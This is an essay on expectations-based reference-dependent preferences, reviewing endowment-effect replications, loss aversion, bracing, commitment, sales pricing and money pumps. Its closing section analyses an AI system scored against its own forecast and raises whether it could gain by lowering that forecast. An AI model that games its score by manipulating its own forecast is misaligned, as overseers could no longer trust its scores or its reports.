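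Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, found no sign that expectations alone produce the endowment effect. In their later experiments, a coin toss gave each subject either a mug or a pen, and the chance of being able to exchange it was again 10% or 90%. The 560 subjects tended to keep what they had been given, but those with a 10% chance of exchanging it were slightly less likely to keep it than those with a 90% chance. The difference was not significant, but the results were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as Ericson and Fuster's. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to vary what subjects expected to receive and likewise found no effect on how much they valued the good.

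Ericson and Fuster also ran an experiment in which 112 subjects named the lowest price they would accept for a mug. Camerer and colleagues repeated this one too, with 262 subjects, and found an effect 69% as large as the original (p = 0.055). This result is more encouraging for the theory than the other replication, but it does not settle the disagreement over exchanges because it tested a different task.

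### When a probability sinks in

Heffetz suggests that these experiments conflict because subjects can understand a probability without getting used to it. Kőszegi and Rabin require only that the expectation be a recent belief rather than a brand-new one. In a laboratory, that belief is often about five minutes old, and subjects may have spent the time answering a questionnaire. Ericson and Fuster's subjects heard the odds read aloud and saw them in a diagram, whereas Heffetz and List's read them on paper. Both groups could have stated the odds correctly, but only Ericson and Fuster's subjects may have gotten used to them.

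To test this, Heffetz gave each of 269 subjects in Jerusalem either a water bottle or a chocolate bar, and told them that a die roll would decide whether their later choice to keep or exchange it counted. The chance that it counted was five in six for some subjects and one in six for others. Half of the subjects then practised with the relevant odds. They rolled a die 18 times, coloured a square blue each time they rolled a four and red for any other number, counted the squares, and described in words how likely they were to take each item home. The other half did the same exercise with odd and even numbers, which gave them no information about their own odds. In a second study, 211 more subjects did the relevant practice.

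The table combines these results with those of two comparable experiments by Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 subjects. Each figure is the endowment effect in percentage points, meaning how much more often people chose an item if they started with it than if they started with the other one.

| Preparation | Choice will probably count | Choice probably won't count |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, or practice with irrelevant odds | 21 | 7 |
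| Practice with the relevant odds | 2 | 20 |

People whose choice probably won't count have the strongest reason to expect to keep their item, so the theory predicts that the endowment effect will be at least as large in the right-hand column as in the left. It was larger only after practice with the relevant odds. The difference between the two rows has a p-value of 0.02, which Heffetz calls suggestive rather than significant, and the pattern was weaker in the second study than in the first. The pattern is also stronger than the preferred personal equilibrium predicts. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the endowment effect should begin to shrink only when the chance that the choice counts exceeds five in six, the highest chance Heffetz used.

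Heffetz also tested this idea in the effort experiment, adding practice with the odds to a version of Gneezy and colleagues' design. The first version had 127 subjects, and the second, in which the practice was closer to the task, had 120. Neither produced a significant difference in effort.

If Heffetz is right about exchanges, a person's reference point can differ from her forecast even without self-deception. A subject can correctly forecast that she will probably keep her chocolate bar without yet feeling its absence as a loss. This would also make it harder to manage one's expectations. A student who tells herself the night before her results that she has failed may change her forecast but not her reference point, and she might have to imagine the failure repeatedly before doing so reduced her disappointment. However, researchers need a separate measure of whether the odds have sunk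 in. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could explain away any failed experiment by saying that they had not.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

Almost all of these tests assume that everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that this assumption could explain much of the conflict in the results. If some people weigh gains more heavily than losses (λ below 1), the same change in expectations should push them in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, and the two responses can offset each other in the average.

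They first measured how 500 students in San Diego felt about risk in their pay. The students said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different piece rates, some fixed and some uncertain. A loss-averse person works less when her pay is uncertain, and a gain-seeking person works more. The students then chose how much to work under two further schemes. In each, they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per line. Otherwise they received $20 or nothing, regardless of their work. In the "high" scheme the chance of $20 was 45% and the chance of nothing 5%, and in the "low" scheme these were reversed. With η = 1, the value of transcribing another line is then:

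| λ | Low scheme | High scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| 3 | 2 cents | 18 cents |

Among the 453 students whose answers allowed an estimate, the average λ was 1.65, and about 29% were gain-seeking. On average, students worked about 26% more in the high scheme than in the low one. This difference tended to be larger for more loss-averse students, although the correlation was modest (0.18). Each student chose under both schemes, which may have encouraged some to treat the schemes differently. Comparing separate groups of students gave similar but noisier results.

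In a second experiment, 1,024 subjects in Bonn chose whether to exchange household objects. In one condition, subjects faced a 50% chance of having to exchange their object regardless of their choice. About a quarter of all subjects were gain-seeking, and they responded to the chance of a forced exchange in the opposite direction from the loss-averse subjects, as the theory predicts.

These are the largest experiments on the question, and they are good evidence that expectations influence reference points, but they also show that other things do. In the first experiment, even gain-seeking students worked slightly more in the high scheme, though in theory they should have worked less. Loss-averse students responded less than their own λ implied. A student's λ for work was almost unrelated to her λ for gambles (correlation 0.09), and her λ for gambles did not predict how she responded to the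 two schemes. Measurement error could account for some of this, since half of the individual estimates were statistically indistinguishable from loss neutrality. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also mention inattention and slow-moving reference points as possible explanations.

In *Searching for the Reference Point* (2019), Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu estimated which reference point best accounted for people's choices between high-stakes gambles, without trying to change their expectations. The most common reference points were the status quo and the best amount that a person could be sure of getting, and there was little support for expectations. Subjects made their choices as the gambles appeared, so they had little time to form expectations. The result is therefore better evidence about quick decisions than about a salary that someone has counted on for months.

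### Expectations that turn out to be wrong

In most laboratory tests, the experimenter tells subjects the true odds, but outside the laboratory people make their own forecasts, which are often too high. Theories in which people choose their beliefs work only if false beliefs affect how outcomes feel, so it matters for these theories whether a mistaken forecast can serve as a reference point.

Fischer and Grosch (2025), in *Contract breach with overconfident expectations*, studied this in an experiment with students in Ghana and analysed 172 contracts. A seller worked on 25 puzzles, earning one good for each correct answer, and then estimated how many she had solved. She promised some of these goods to a buyer at 1 cedi each, in return for an investment that made them more valuable. The promise was not enforceable, so after learning her true output she could break it and sell the goods elsewhere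 for 2.50 cedis each.

Among sellers who had overestimated their output, 54% broke their promise, compared with 21% of the others. When they learned their actual output, 43% of the overconfident sellers were disappointed, compared with 7% of the rest. Overconfident sellers who were more loss-averse were more likely to cheat, which suggests that they were trying to make up for what felt like a loss. Among those who cheated, however, greater overconfidence did not by itself lead to more cheating.

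To see whether mistaken expectations caused the breaches, Fischer and Grosch asked some sellers beforehand whether they thought they had produced more than 20 goods. Fewer than 1% had, but the question raised sellers' estimates by about three goods. Using only the differences that this question created, they estimate that overestimating output by one more good led a seller to withhold about 0.4 more goods from the buyer. But the question may also have led sellers to promise more, and a larger promise leaves more to withhold. The link between overconfidence and breach remains when Fischer and Grosch compare sellers who made similar offers, although that comparison relies on the sellers' own errors rather than on the question. They also showed each seller her expected and actual payoffs side by side just before she decided, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people compare the two.

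With those reservations, the study suggests that a reference point can follow a forecast even when the forecast is wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function allows this, but their assumption of rational expectations rules it out. The result also supports the claim that a false belief can change how an outcome feels, which is one part of the view that people choose beliefs for their effects. It does not show that anyone chose the belief for that effect.

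Evidence from ordinary work is similar but harder to interpret. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used New York taxi drivers' average earnings on each day of the week to measure what they expected, and found that drivers behaved as if they had targets for income and hours near those averages. In a field experiment, Fehr, Goette and Lienhard (2013), in *Loss Aversion and Effort*, randomly delayed workers' progress toward a possible earnings target. The delayed workers then worked harder if they earned a piece rate, but not if they earned a fixed wage. Both results fit expected income and an aspiration level equally well as the reference point, because a worker who wants to make $200 has the same reason to catch up as one who expects to.

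### Bracing for bad news

If reference points at least partly follow expectations, people have something to gain from expecting less. Psychologists call it "bracing" when people lower their predictions as bad news becomes possible. James Shepperd and colleagues reported in 1996 that students' predictions of their own exam scores fell as the time to receive them drew near. The students expected higher scores than they received early on, and lower ones near the end. *On Averting Negative Emotion* (Cho and Cho, 2018) summarizes this work and a later review by Carroll and colleagues.

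Better information could explain why the students' early optimism disappeared, but not why they later underestimated their marks. The timing fits Macera Parra's model of fading optimism but fits Kőszegi and Rabin's theory poorly, because their agent cannot hold a belief she knows is too pessimistic or change her reference point at the last minute.

In *Blessed Are Those Who Expect Nothing* (2003), Wilco van Dijk, Marcel Zeelenberg and Joop van der Pligt tested the motive more directly by varying when people expected to learn their result on a test and how personally relevant the test was. People lowered their expectations when the test was personally relevant and the result would come soon. Disappointment is most threatening then, so the finding favours the view that people adjust their beliefs because of the effects those beliefs have. But waiting for an important result also makes people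 anxious, and anxiety could make failure seem more likely even if people aren't trying to limit their disappointment.

It is also unclear whether people who brace believe what they say. A student who says she has surely failed may want to appear modest, or to prepare her parents. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, distinguish three kinds of belief: deep belief, which guides a person's actions; stated belief, which is what she says; and experienced belief, which determines how she feels after saying it. If the student says she has failed but books a restaurant to celebrate, her stated belief is more pessimistic than her deep one. She is protected from disappointment only if her experienced belief has become more pessimistic too.

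Questionnaires about exam marks record what people say they believe. Paying people for accurate predictions gives them a reason to say what they really believe, and watching whether they prepare for failure shows what guides their actions. Neither method directly reveals what they will feel. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's own experiment, subjects repeatedly judged how well they were doing in a contest. These judgments could raise their hopes of winning but could not improve their performance. Financial incentives made the judgments more self-deceptive, and confidence was highest among subjects who deceived themselves moderately. This is evidence that incentives can distort what people tell themselves, but in this experiment they distorted it towards hope rather than pessimism.

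### Setting a low goal

Cho and Cho asked whether lowering a goal prevents disappointment. They had 139 business students complete two short tasks that emphasized either seeking success or avoiding failure. The students then chose a monthly return between 0% and 20% that would satisfy them and picked stocks from a fictitious list. The computer reported a return just above the one they had named, regardless of which stocks they picked.

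Students whose tasks had emphasized avoiding failure set lower goals, and their answers to later questions suggested that they did this partly to avoid disappointment. But when students saw only their return, those with low goals rated their disappointment at an average of 5.4 on a nine-point scale, while those with high goals rated theirs at 3.1. When the screen also reminded students of their goals, the averages were 3.0 and 2.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cho and Cho conclude that people who set low goals later compare their results with a better outcome that might have happened.

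In the experiment, the computer matched each return to the student's goal, so students with low goals also got lower returns. The experiment therefore does not show that low expectations backfire. A fair test would give both groups the same return. The main comparison also left out students whose goals did not fit the task they had received, so the remaining groups were no longer fully random.

A return that would satisfy someone is an aspiration level, not a forecast. A student can say that 4% would satisfy her while expecting 10%. If she then gets 4%, she has met her aspiration level but fallen short of her forecast, and her disappointment is what we would expect if her reference point were still the forecast. The experiment's most useful finding is therefore the students' motive for setting low goals. Some people try to manage disappointment in advance, but lowering the return they call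 satisfactory may not lower the one they compare the result with.

### Feeling better and meaning to

Zeckhauser and Viscusi (2025), in *Managed Expectations Theory*, separate the effect of low expectations from whether people hold them on purpose. Four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults strongly supported their first hypothesis, that the probability a person assigns to an outcome beforehand acts as a reference point. People got more utility from a good outcome if they had thought it less likely, and were less unhappy with a bad outcome if they had thought it more likely. Pessimism helped in both cases, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts.

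The second hypothesis is that people know this and deliberately make their estimates too pessimistic. The evidence is that good outcomes participants called "likely" happened far more often than bad outcomes they called "likely". People thus seem to require a higher probability before calling a good outcome likely.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe this second hypothesis as a conjecture, and the evidence for it has other explanations. People often use "likely" as a warning. Someone may call a flood likely at odds of one in four because she ought to move her car, but call a sunny day likely only at three in four because she doesn't need to prepare for it. She could believe the correct probability in both cases. Even if her estimates are too pessimistic and she feels better as a result, the cause may be temperament or bad experiences. To show that she is managing her expectations, researchers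 would have to find that her estimates become more pessimistic when she stands to be more disappointed but has the same information.

Fischer and Grosch's data allow a rough check for deliberate pessimism. More loss-averse sellers had more to gain from a low estimate, but their estimates were no lower relative to their true output than those of other sellers (a correlation of −0.004). They did not promise less either. This counts against deliberate pessimism, but a correct estimate earned a bonus of 5 cedis, which sellers could lose by being too pessimistic. They might behave differently without a reward for accuracy.

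Pessimism may be absent because people do not foresee how much losses will hurt. *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?* (Imas, Sadoff and Samek, 2017) compares two contracts with the same payoffs. Under the first, workers received a bonus if they performed well. Under the second, they received the bonus at the start and lost it if they performed badly. People worked harder when they stood to lose the bonus. If they foresaw the pain of losing it and wanted only to avoid that pain, they should have preferred the first contract, but they tended to prefer the second.

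If the workers did not know they were loss averse, that could explain why they did not avoid the second contract, but not why they preferred it. Imas and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people foresaw their loss aversion and chose the second contract to make themselves work harder. The contract resembles the goals in Suvorov and van de Ven's model, except that the threat of a loss comes from the early payment rather than from a forecast. By choosing it, the workers gave themselves a higher reference point without having to believe anything false.

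## What an agent loses by taking its expectations as given

The workers whom Imas and colleagues studied chose to receive their bonus in advance, which changed their reference point before the work began and so changed what they would later want to do. An agent in personal equilibrium often has reason to take such a step. She can't change her expectations by the time she acts, but she formed them by foreseeing what she would do. If she had been going to act differently, she would have expected something else and might have been better off.

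Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that the plan with the highest utility beforehand is often not a personal equilibrium. One example is the buyer who took out insurance late and ended up with −100, when committing early would have given her −80.

### Shoes that may turn out to be free

Another of Kőszegi and Rabin's shoe examples shows how much a shopper's attachment can cost her. The shoes are again worth $1 to her. The price will be either zero or $0.50, with equal probability, and she will learn which at the store. Let η = 1 and, to make the effect large, let λ = 9. She can consider three plans:

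| Plan | Utility if she followed it | What she would do on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | Take free shoes (2, against 0 for refusing) |
| Buy only if free | −1.5 | Buy at $0.50 as well (−3.5, against −4.5 for refusing) |
| Buy at both prices | −0.25 | Follow the plan |

She cannot expect to go without shoes, because she would take a free pair. The chance of getting a free pair makes her attached enough to the shoes that she would also pay $0.50 for them. Buying at both prices is the only personal equilibrium for any positive η and any λ above 1.

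The value of this equilibrium depends on λ. If the shoes are free, she gets 1 from the shoes and a gain of 0.25 from not paying the $0.50 she had half expected to pay. If they cost $0.50, she gets 0.5 in consumption utility and a loss of λ/4, because she had half expected to pay nothing. On average, this gives

½(1.25) + ½(0.5 − λ/4) = 0.75 − (λ − 1)/8

The 0.75 is her average consumption utility, and the rest is the penalty for not knowing the price. The total falls below zero once λ exceeds 7. With λ = 9 it is −0.25, so if someone offered in advance to bar her from the store, she would pay up to $0.25.

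Few people are likely to be this loss-averse. With η = 1, a λ of 7 means that a dollar below the reference point matters four times as much as a dollar above it, and the average λ is near 2 in the meta-analysis that Meisner and von Wangenheim cite. A milder oddity appears once λ exceeds 3. At λ = 3, the equilibrium is still worth 0.5, exactly what the shopper would get if the price were certain to be $0.50 and she planned to buy. With any higher λ, she would therefore rather pay $0.50 for certain than have an even chance of paying nothing, for the same reason that she may refuse a free lottery ticket.

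She does well in shoes and money at any λ, because she pays $0.25 on average for something worth $1. Her loss is entirely in gain–loss utility, so someone who recorded only her purchases would not see it.

### The pull to surprise oneself

An agent can lose by taking her expectations as given even when nothing is uncertain. The saver with $100 for two months cannot expect an even split if γ, the weight she puts on news about later consumption, is too low. Kőszegi and Rabin's two-period model also determines how she will divide the money instead and how much worse off that leaves her.

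Suppose she has planned to spend c₁ in the first month and c₂ in the second. For each extra dollar she spends at first, she gets (1 + η)m′(c₁), including the gain from the surprise, and gives up (1 + γηλ)m′(c₂), including the bad news about the second month. She keeps to her plan only if

(1 + η)m′(c₁) ≤ (1 + γηλ)m′(c₂)

With an even split, m′(c₁) and m′(c₂) are equal, and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/λ. If γ is smaller than that, the best plan she can believe in is the one that makes the two sides equal:

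(1 + η)m′(c₁) = (1 + γηλ)m′(c₂)

With logarithmic utility, m′(c) is 1/c. If η = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 0.25, the condition is 2/c₁ = 1.5/c₂, so she spends $57.14, four-sevenths of her money, in the first month and leaves $42.86 for the second. Plans to spend more at first, up to about $70.59, would also be self-fulfilling, because once she expected to spend that much, cutting back would feel like a loss. Her preferred personal equilibrium is the $57.14 plan, which is the least wasteful of these.

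The table shows her utility relative to expecting an even split and keeping to it. (The figures are rounded.)

| She expected to spend at first | She spends | Consumption utility | First-month surprise | News about the second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 | $57.14 | −0.021 | +0.134 | −0.077 | +0.036 |
| $57.14 | $57.14 | −0.021 | 0 | 0 | −0.021 |
| $57.14 | $50 | 0 | −0.267 | +0.039 | −0.229 |

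If she could expect an even split and then spend $57.14, she would be better off. But she knows she would do this, so she expects to spend $57.14 from the start. The extra $7.14 is then no surprise and brings no gain, and she is left with an uneven split of her money. She would give up about $1.03 of her $100 for an account that locked away half of the rest until the second month.

This happens because a gain today counts in full, while news about next month counts only a quarter as much. She isn't impatient, since she values both months equally, before and after. Kőszegi and Rabin note that even without loss aversion (λ = 1), she would behave exactly like a present-biased person with β = (1 + γη)/(1 + η), which is 0.625 here. Loss aversion holds her back by making the bad news hurt more, and with λ = 4 she could keep to an even split. It therefore helps her, although it does the shoe shopper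 so much harm.

Rebecca Stone had already found this kind of overspending in 2005, in a model where news about the future has no weight. With γ = 0, the saver in the example would spend two-thirds of her money in the first month. Kőszegi and Rabin added that concern about the future can prevent the overspending, but only if she has a definite plan that overspending would break.

Uncertainty about income weakens this protection. Suppose γ = 0.5, so that with η = 1 and λ = 2 she can just keep to an even split if she knows her income in advance. If she instead learns her income at the start of the first month, and it could vary widely, her plan must satisfy

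(1 + ηk)m′(c₁) = (1 + γηk)m′(c₂)

where k lies between 1, for the highest possible income, and λ, for the lowest. She then spends between 57% and 60% of her income in the first month, whatever it turns out to be. The reason is that she had already allowed for having more or less in the second month, so taking a little from it no longer feels like a pure loss. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people may adopt rigid budgets for this reason, even where flexibility would seem useful.

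A completely unexpected change in income has a similar effect. She spends a small windfall at once, when the gain counts in full, and covers a small shortfall by spending less in the second month, when the news hurts less. If she is equally likely to find $2 or lose $2, and expected neither, her spending rises by $1 on average in the first month and falls by $1 on average in the second.

Kőszegi and Rabin's agent evaluates news by comparing her new beliefs with her old ones percentile by percentile. When much uncertainty still lies ahead, a slight improvement counts as a gain at almost every percentile, and a slight deterioration as a loss, so a tiny change in the news can abruptly change how much she cares about the future. In *Prospective Gain-Loss Utility*, Pagel (2019) instead assumes that the agent feels gains and losses only over the uncertainty that has just been resolved. This removes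 the jump and makes models with many periods easier to solve. In Pagel's work on saving over a lifetime, people overspend during their working years, while their income is uncertain. After retirement their income is certain, so overspending would mean a sure loss later, and they cut back. This fits the drop in spending that economists observe at retirement.

### Paying not to know

In standard theory, free information cannot hurt an agent who acts alone, because she can ignore it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model it can, because it changes her expectations whether or not she acts on it. Suppose she has an even chance of a prize worth 1 and will learn the result next month. With η = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 0.25, her gain–loss utility averages −0.25. Telling her the result now raises this to about −0.06, because early news hurts less. But a hint that is right 60% of the time lowers it to about −0.253,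 slightly worse than with no hint, because the hint may raise hopes that the result then disappoints.

The difference is tiny for one hint, but it adds up if information keeps arriving in small pieces. In a 1997 experiment by Gneezy and Potters, subjects bet less on a favourable lottery when they saw every result than when they saw the combined results of three rounds. Bellemare and colleagues later attributed most of this effect to how often subjects saw results, not how often they could change their bets. An agent can therefore have reason to commit to looking less often, as well as to spending less.

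### How sellers can profit

A shopper who treats her expectation as fixed will pay more once she expects to buy, and a seller can exploit this. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price, wait until the customer is used to the idea of owning the car, and then raise it. With η = 1 and λ = 3, a customer who was sure of buying at the promised price will pay up to the car's value to her plus half the promised price. If the car is worth $20,000 to her and the dealer promised it for $16,000, she will pay as much as $28,000. If she had not expected to buy a car, she would have paid at most $10,000.

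A lower promise is less effective. After a promise of $8,000, she will pay at most $24,000, because any price looks worse by comparison. The trick also depends on deceiving her. A customer who knows how car dealers operate will expect the higher price and can decide beforehand to stay away.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, show that a seller can profit without deceiving anyone. Their shopper knows the probability of every price and correctly predicts what she will do. Suppose a jacket is worth $100 to her, with η = 1 and λ = 3 again. The store will charge $48 with a probability of one in four and $130 otherwise. Her plans then have these values in dollars:

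| Plan | Consumption utility | Gains and losses | Total | Would she keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, she would buy at $48 |
| Buy only at $48 | 13 | −55.5 | −42.5 | Yes |
| Buy at either price | −9.5 | −30.75 | −40.25 | Yes |

She would most like to expect no jacket, but if she then found it for $48, buying would be worth 8 to her and leaving would be worth nothing. So she knows she will buy it in the sale, which leaves her unsure whether she will get the jacket. The least painful way to end the uncertainty is to plan on buying it at $130 as well. She then pays $109.50 on average for a jacket worth $100. A store that charged one fixed price could never get more than $100 from her.

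The most profitable scheme in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model uses many sale prices, each with a small probability. The lowest is $50, which the buyer would accept even if she had expected to buy nothing. Since she expects to buy at $50, she will also accept slightly more, and since she expects to buy at that price too, she will accept slightly more again. The sale prices run up to about $81, and the regular price is about $147. On average, the scheme makes her pay more than the jacket is worth to her, and it leaves her worse off than if she never bought it. This result holds for any λ above 1, whereas the shoe example needs extreme loss aversion.

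However, the scheme also requires the store to know how much she values the jacket, since a customer who valued it at $200 would be glad to shop there. The store must also be able to commit to holding sales, because once she expects to buy, it would rather not offer the low price. Competition protects her if two stores announce their pricing policies before she chooses between them, because she avoids the one that manipulates her, and both end up charging a fixed price equal to their cost. She is also safe if checking the price is enough trouble, because she can then plan to stay at home and expect to follow through.

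Supermarket prices broadly resemble the model's. Regular prices change about once a year, while sale prices change often. But temporary prices average only 22% below the regular price, whereas the smallest discount in the example is about 45%. Stores may also hold sales to reach customers who would not pay the regular price. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no compelling evidence on how important their mechanism is compared with explanations like this one. They suggest testing whether stores make more profit at regular prices than during sales, as their model predicts. The main rival theories predict equal or lower profits at regular prices.

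Auctioneers can create the same attachment. A reserve price is the lowest bid a seller will accept, and a bidder who knows she cannot meet it has no hope of winning, so she feels no loss when she doesn't. Balzer and Rosato (2023) show in *Never Say Never* that the seller earns more by keeping the reserve price secret and drawing it at random, with a very small chance that it is low. Almost every bidder then has some hope of winning, and each bids more to avoid losing what she hopes for. The seller can get a similar effect by sometimes negotiating with bidders after an auction fails to reach a public reserve price. Balzer and Rosato assume that bidders are loss-averse about the item but not about money, so paying more than expected does not cause them the pain that limits what the jacket seller can charge.

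### Whether her choices are consistent

Economists often judge preferences by whether they produce consistent choices. The usual standard is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) asked what Kőszegi and Rabin's theory implies about choices among outcomes that are certain.

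An option x holds against y if an agent who expects x would not switch to y. A personal equilibrium is an available option that holds against every other available option. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the theory places no further restriction on observed choices. Any choices that come from maximizing a relation of this kind, even an intransitive one, are compatible with some version of Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function.

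For example, suppose that a store sells shoes worth $1 to the agent and a hat worth $0.70, each for $0.40, and that she can have only one of them. Let η = 1 and λ = 3. If she expects to buy nothing, she won't buy the hat, because it would give her a utility of −0.2, while buying nothing gives her 0. If she expects to buy the hat, she won't switch to the shoes, because they would give her −0.5, while the hat gives her 0.3. But if she expects to buy nothing and the shoes are available, she will buy them, because they would give her 0.4. She may therefore choose nothing over the hat and the hat over the shoes, but never nothing over the shoes.

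This kind of inconsistency makes her reluctant to trade, which protects her money. When outcomes are certain and the gain–loss function is made of two straight lines, she gives up what she expected only for something with more consumption utility, because gains never outweigh losses of the same size. Consumption utility cannot rise with every trade and end up where it began, so no series of surprise offers can bring her back to where she started, even if she gets used to each new possession before the next offer.

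A similar rule covers gambles. If she would leave one option for a second, the second for a third and so on, she will not leave the last for the first. Munro and Sugden (2003) defended this rule by arguing that an agent who broke it would lose money without limit. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, derives it from the weaker assumption that the agent always has some option she can settle on, and finds that commonly used versions of Kőszegi and Rabin's model satisfy it.

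Planned choices are less orderly. Freeman illustrates this with "Loss-averse Larry", who has η = 1 and λ = 3 and always chooses his preferred personal equilibrium. His options are a sure $1,000; gamble A, which gives him an even chance of $2,900 or nothing; and gamble B, which gives him a 50% chance of nothing, a 25% chance of $2,000 and a 25% chance of $4,100.

| He expected | Utility of the sure $1,000 | Utility of gamble A | Utility of gamble B |
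|---|---|---|---|
| The sure $1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Gamble A | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| Gamble B | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

If Larry is offered the $1,000 or gamble A, he could expect to choose either, and he plans on the $1,000. If he is offered gamble A or gamble B, he plans on A. But if he is offered the $1,000 or gamble B, he cannot expect to take the $1,000, because if he did expect it, he would switch to B, so he ends up with B and a utility of −262.5. His pairwise choices therefore form a cycle. Before choosing between the $1,000 and gamble B, he would pay up to $1,262.50 to have B withdrawn, which is more than the $1,000 he would then receive.

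Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, describes this behaviour as a choice in two steps. The agent first rules out every option she would abandon if she expected it, then picks the best of the rest. The theory is still testable because it requires an agent who would choose x from each of two sets of options to be willing to choose it when the sets are combined. That excludes a well-known experimental pattern in which someone prefers x to either y or z alone but chooses y when all three are available. Freeman shows that no pattern of choices would contradict the theory if reference points could be anything.

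An agent who commits early ranks every option by one number, U(F | F), so her choices are transitive. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that if gains and losses are linear and she never chooses dominated options, her preferences are exactly those that belong to both rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility, two older families of theories. In rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. In quadratic utility, the value of a gamble depends on the probabilities of pairs of outcomes.

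The lottery ticket illustrates the link with rank-dependent utility. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a ticket that wins with probability p is worth p² times the prize, so she treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Someone who felt no disappointment but was pessimistic about odds in this way would make the same choices, so her choices alone cannot establish that she is protecting herself from disappointment.

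### Money pumps and paying for commitment

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up where she started but with less money. Larry's circle seems to allow one. Suppose he has gamble B, and a trader announces that tomorrow Larry can pay $1 to swap it for gamble A. He plans to accept, and does. Once he is used to A, the trader offers him the sure $1,000 on the same terms, and then gamble B again. Larry now has the gamble he began with and is $3 poorer.

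This money pump works only if Larry believes each offer is the last and can change his plans without emotional cost. If he foresaw the whole series, he would see that the first trade leads back to the same gamble with $3 less. He would prefer to keep the $3 whatever he expected, so he would refuse. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people foresee their choices correctly, which rules out the pump. A less far-sighted agent with the same preferences would be vulnerable to it.

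Paying for commitment is different, because the agent does not return to her starting point. The shoe shopper with λ = 9 who pays to stay out of the store has less money, but she no longer faces an uncertain price. Freeman shows that if such an agent ranks sets of options by what she will choose from them, she pays to remove an option only when removing it changes her choice. Under theories of temptation, she might also pay to remove a cake she would have resisted.

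A commitment that does not bind can be used as a money pump. Suppose the shopper pays the store $0.20 to bar her, and so expects no shoes. The shoes turn out to be free, and the store offers to let her in for $0.15. The shoes would give her 1 in consumption utility and a gain of 1, while the fee would reduce her consumption utility by 0.15 and give her a loss of 1.35. Going in is therefore worth 0.5 to her, and staying out is worth 0. She pays, and has spent $0.35 on shoes she could have had for free. Had she known the store would make this offer, she would not have paid it to bar her.

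Someone could also create an unwelcome option in order to charge her for removing it. If a trader opened the shoe store and then took $0.20 to close it to her, she would be back where she began, but $0.20 poorer. This is closer to extortion than to a money pump, because she never agreed to the store's opening and would have refused if asked beforehand.

The usual defence of these payments is that, if a loss is a painful feeling, someone who pays $0.20 to avoid it has no more wasted her money than someone who pays for an anaesthetic. This defence requires that she would feel the loss if she did not pay, and that she predicts the feeling correctly. An agent who underestimates how far her reference point will adjust will pay too little for commitment.

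If consumption utility is the better measure of welfare, as Kőszegi and Rabin suspect, the shoe shopper gains $0.75 on average from visiting the store, so paying to stay away is a mistake. But the jacket buyer still loses $9.50. Heidhues and Kőszegi's pricing scheme is the most serious objection to taking one's expectations as given, because it harms the agent even if her feelings do not count.

Taking expectations as given can also be defended for agents who use their reference points as goals. Suvorov and van de Ven's worker does her task only because she would lose an expected reward if she shirked, and the saver with λ = 4 keeps to an even split because overspending would spoil a month she is counting on. If either could lower her expectation at the moment of temptation, she would no longer face the loss that keeps her from giving in. Taking the expectation as given exposes her to the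 jacket seller but also lets her carry out her plans, and which matters more depends on how often she meets each situation. An agent that does not feel losses and does not need them to pursue its goals gets nothing in return for what it gives up to avoid them.

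## An AI whose aspiration follows its own forecasts

A designer can give an AI system an incentive to manage its expectations without giving it feelings. Suppose the system forecasts how many points it will earn on a task, uses the forecast as its aspiration level, and gets credit for beating it. If the result is x and the forecast is f, its score is x + μ(x − f), where μ is Kőszegi and Rabin's piecewise-linear gain–loss function.

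The forecast, aspiration level and reference point are the same number when an AI's aspiration follows its own forecasts. Whether the AI can gain by lowering that number depends on how it forms the forecast.

No published study appears to examine exactly this design. The closest, *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015), defines an artificial agent's happiness as the difference between what it gets and what it expected. The calculations below are therefore original unless a source is cited. They use η = 1 and λ = 3 and treat the forecast as the average result the agent expects, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin's reference point is a full probability distribution over outcomes.

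### A forecast fixed before the agent acts

If the agent cannot change its forecast, it can improve its score only by getting a better result. Like a person who decides late, it never chooses a dominated option.

The forecast still affects how much risk the agent takes. Suppose the agent can have 100 points for certain or an even chance of 60 or 150, which averages 105. With a forecast of 100, the certain option scores 100 and the gamble only 70, because a shortfall of 40 subtracts more than a surplus of 50 adds. With a forecast of 50, neither outcome of the gamble falls short, so the gamble scores 160 and the certain option 150. Whoever sets the forecast can therefore make the agent more or less cautious.

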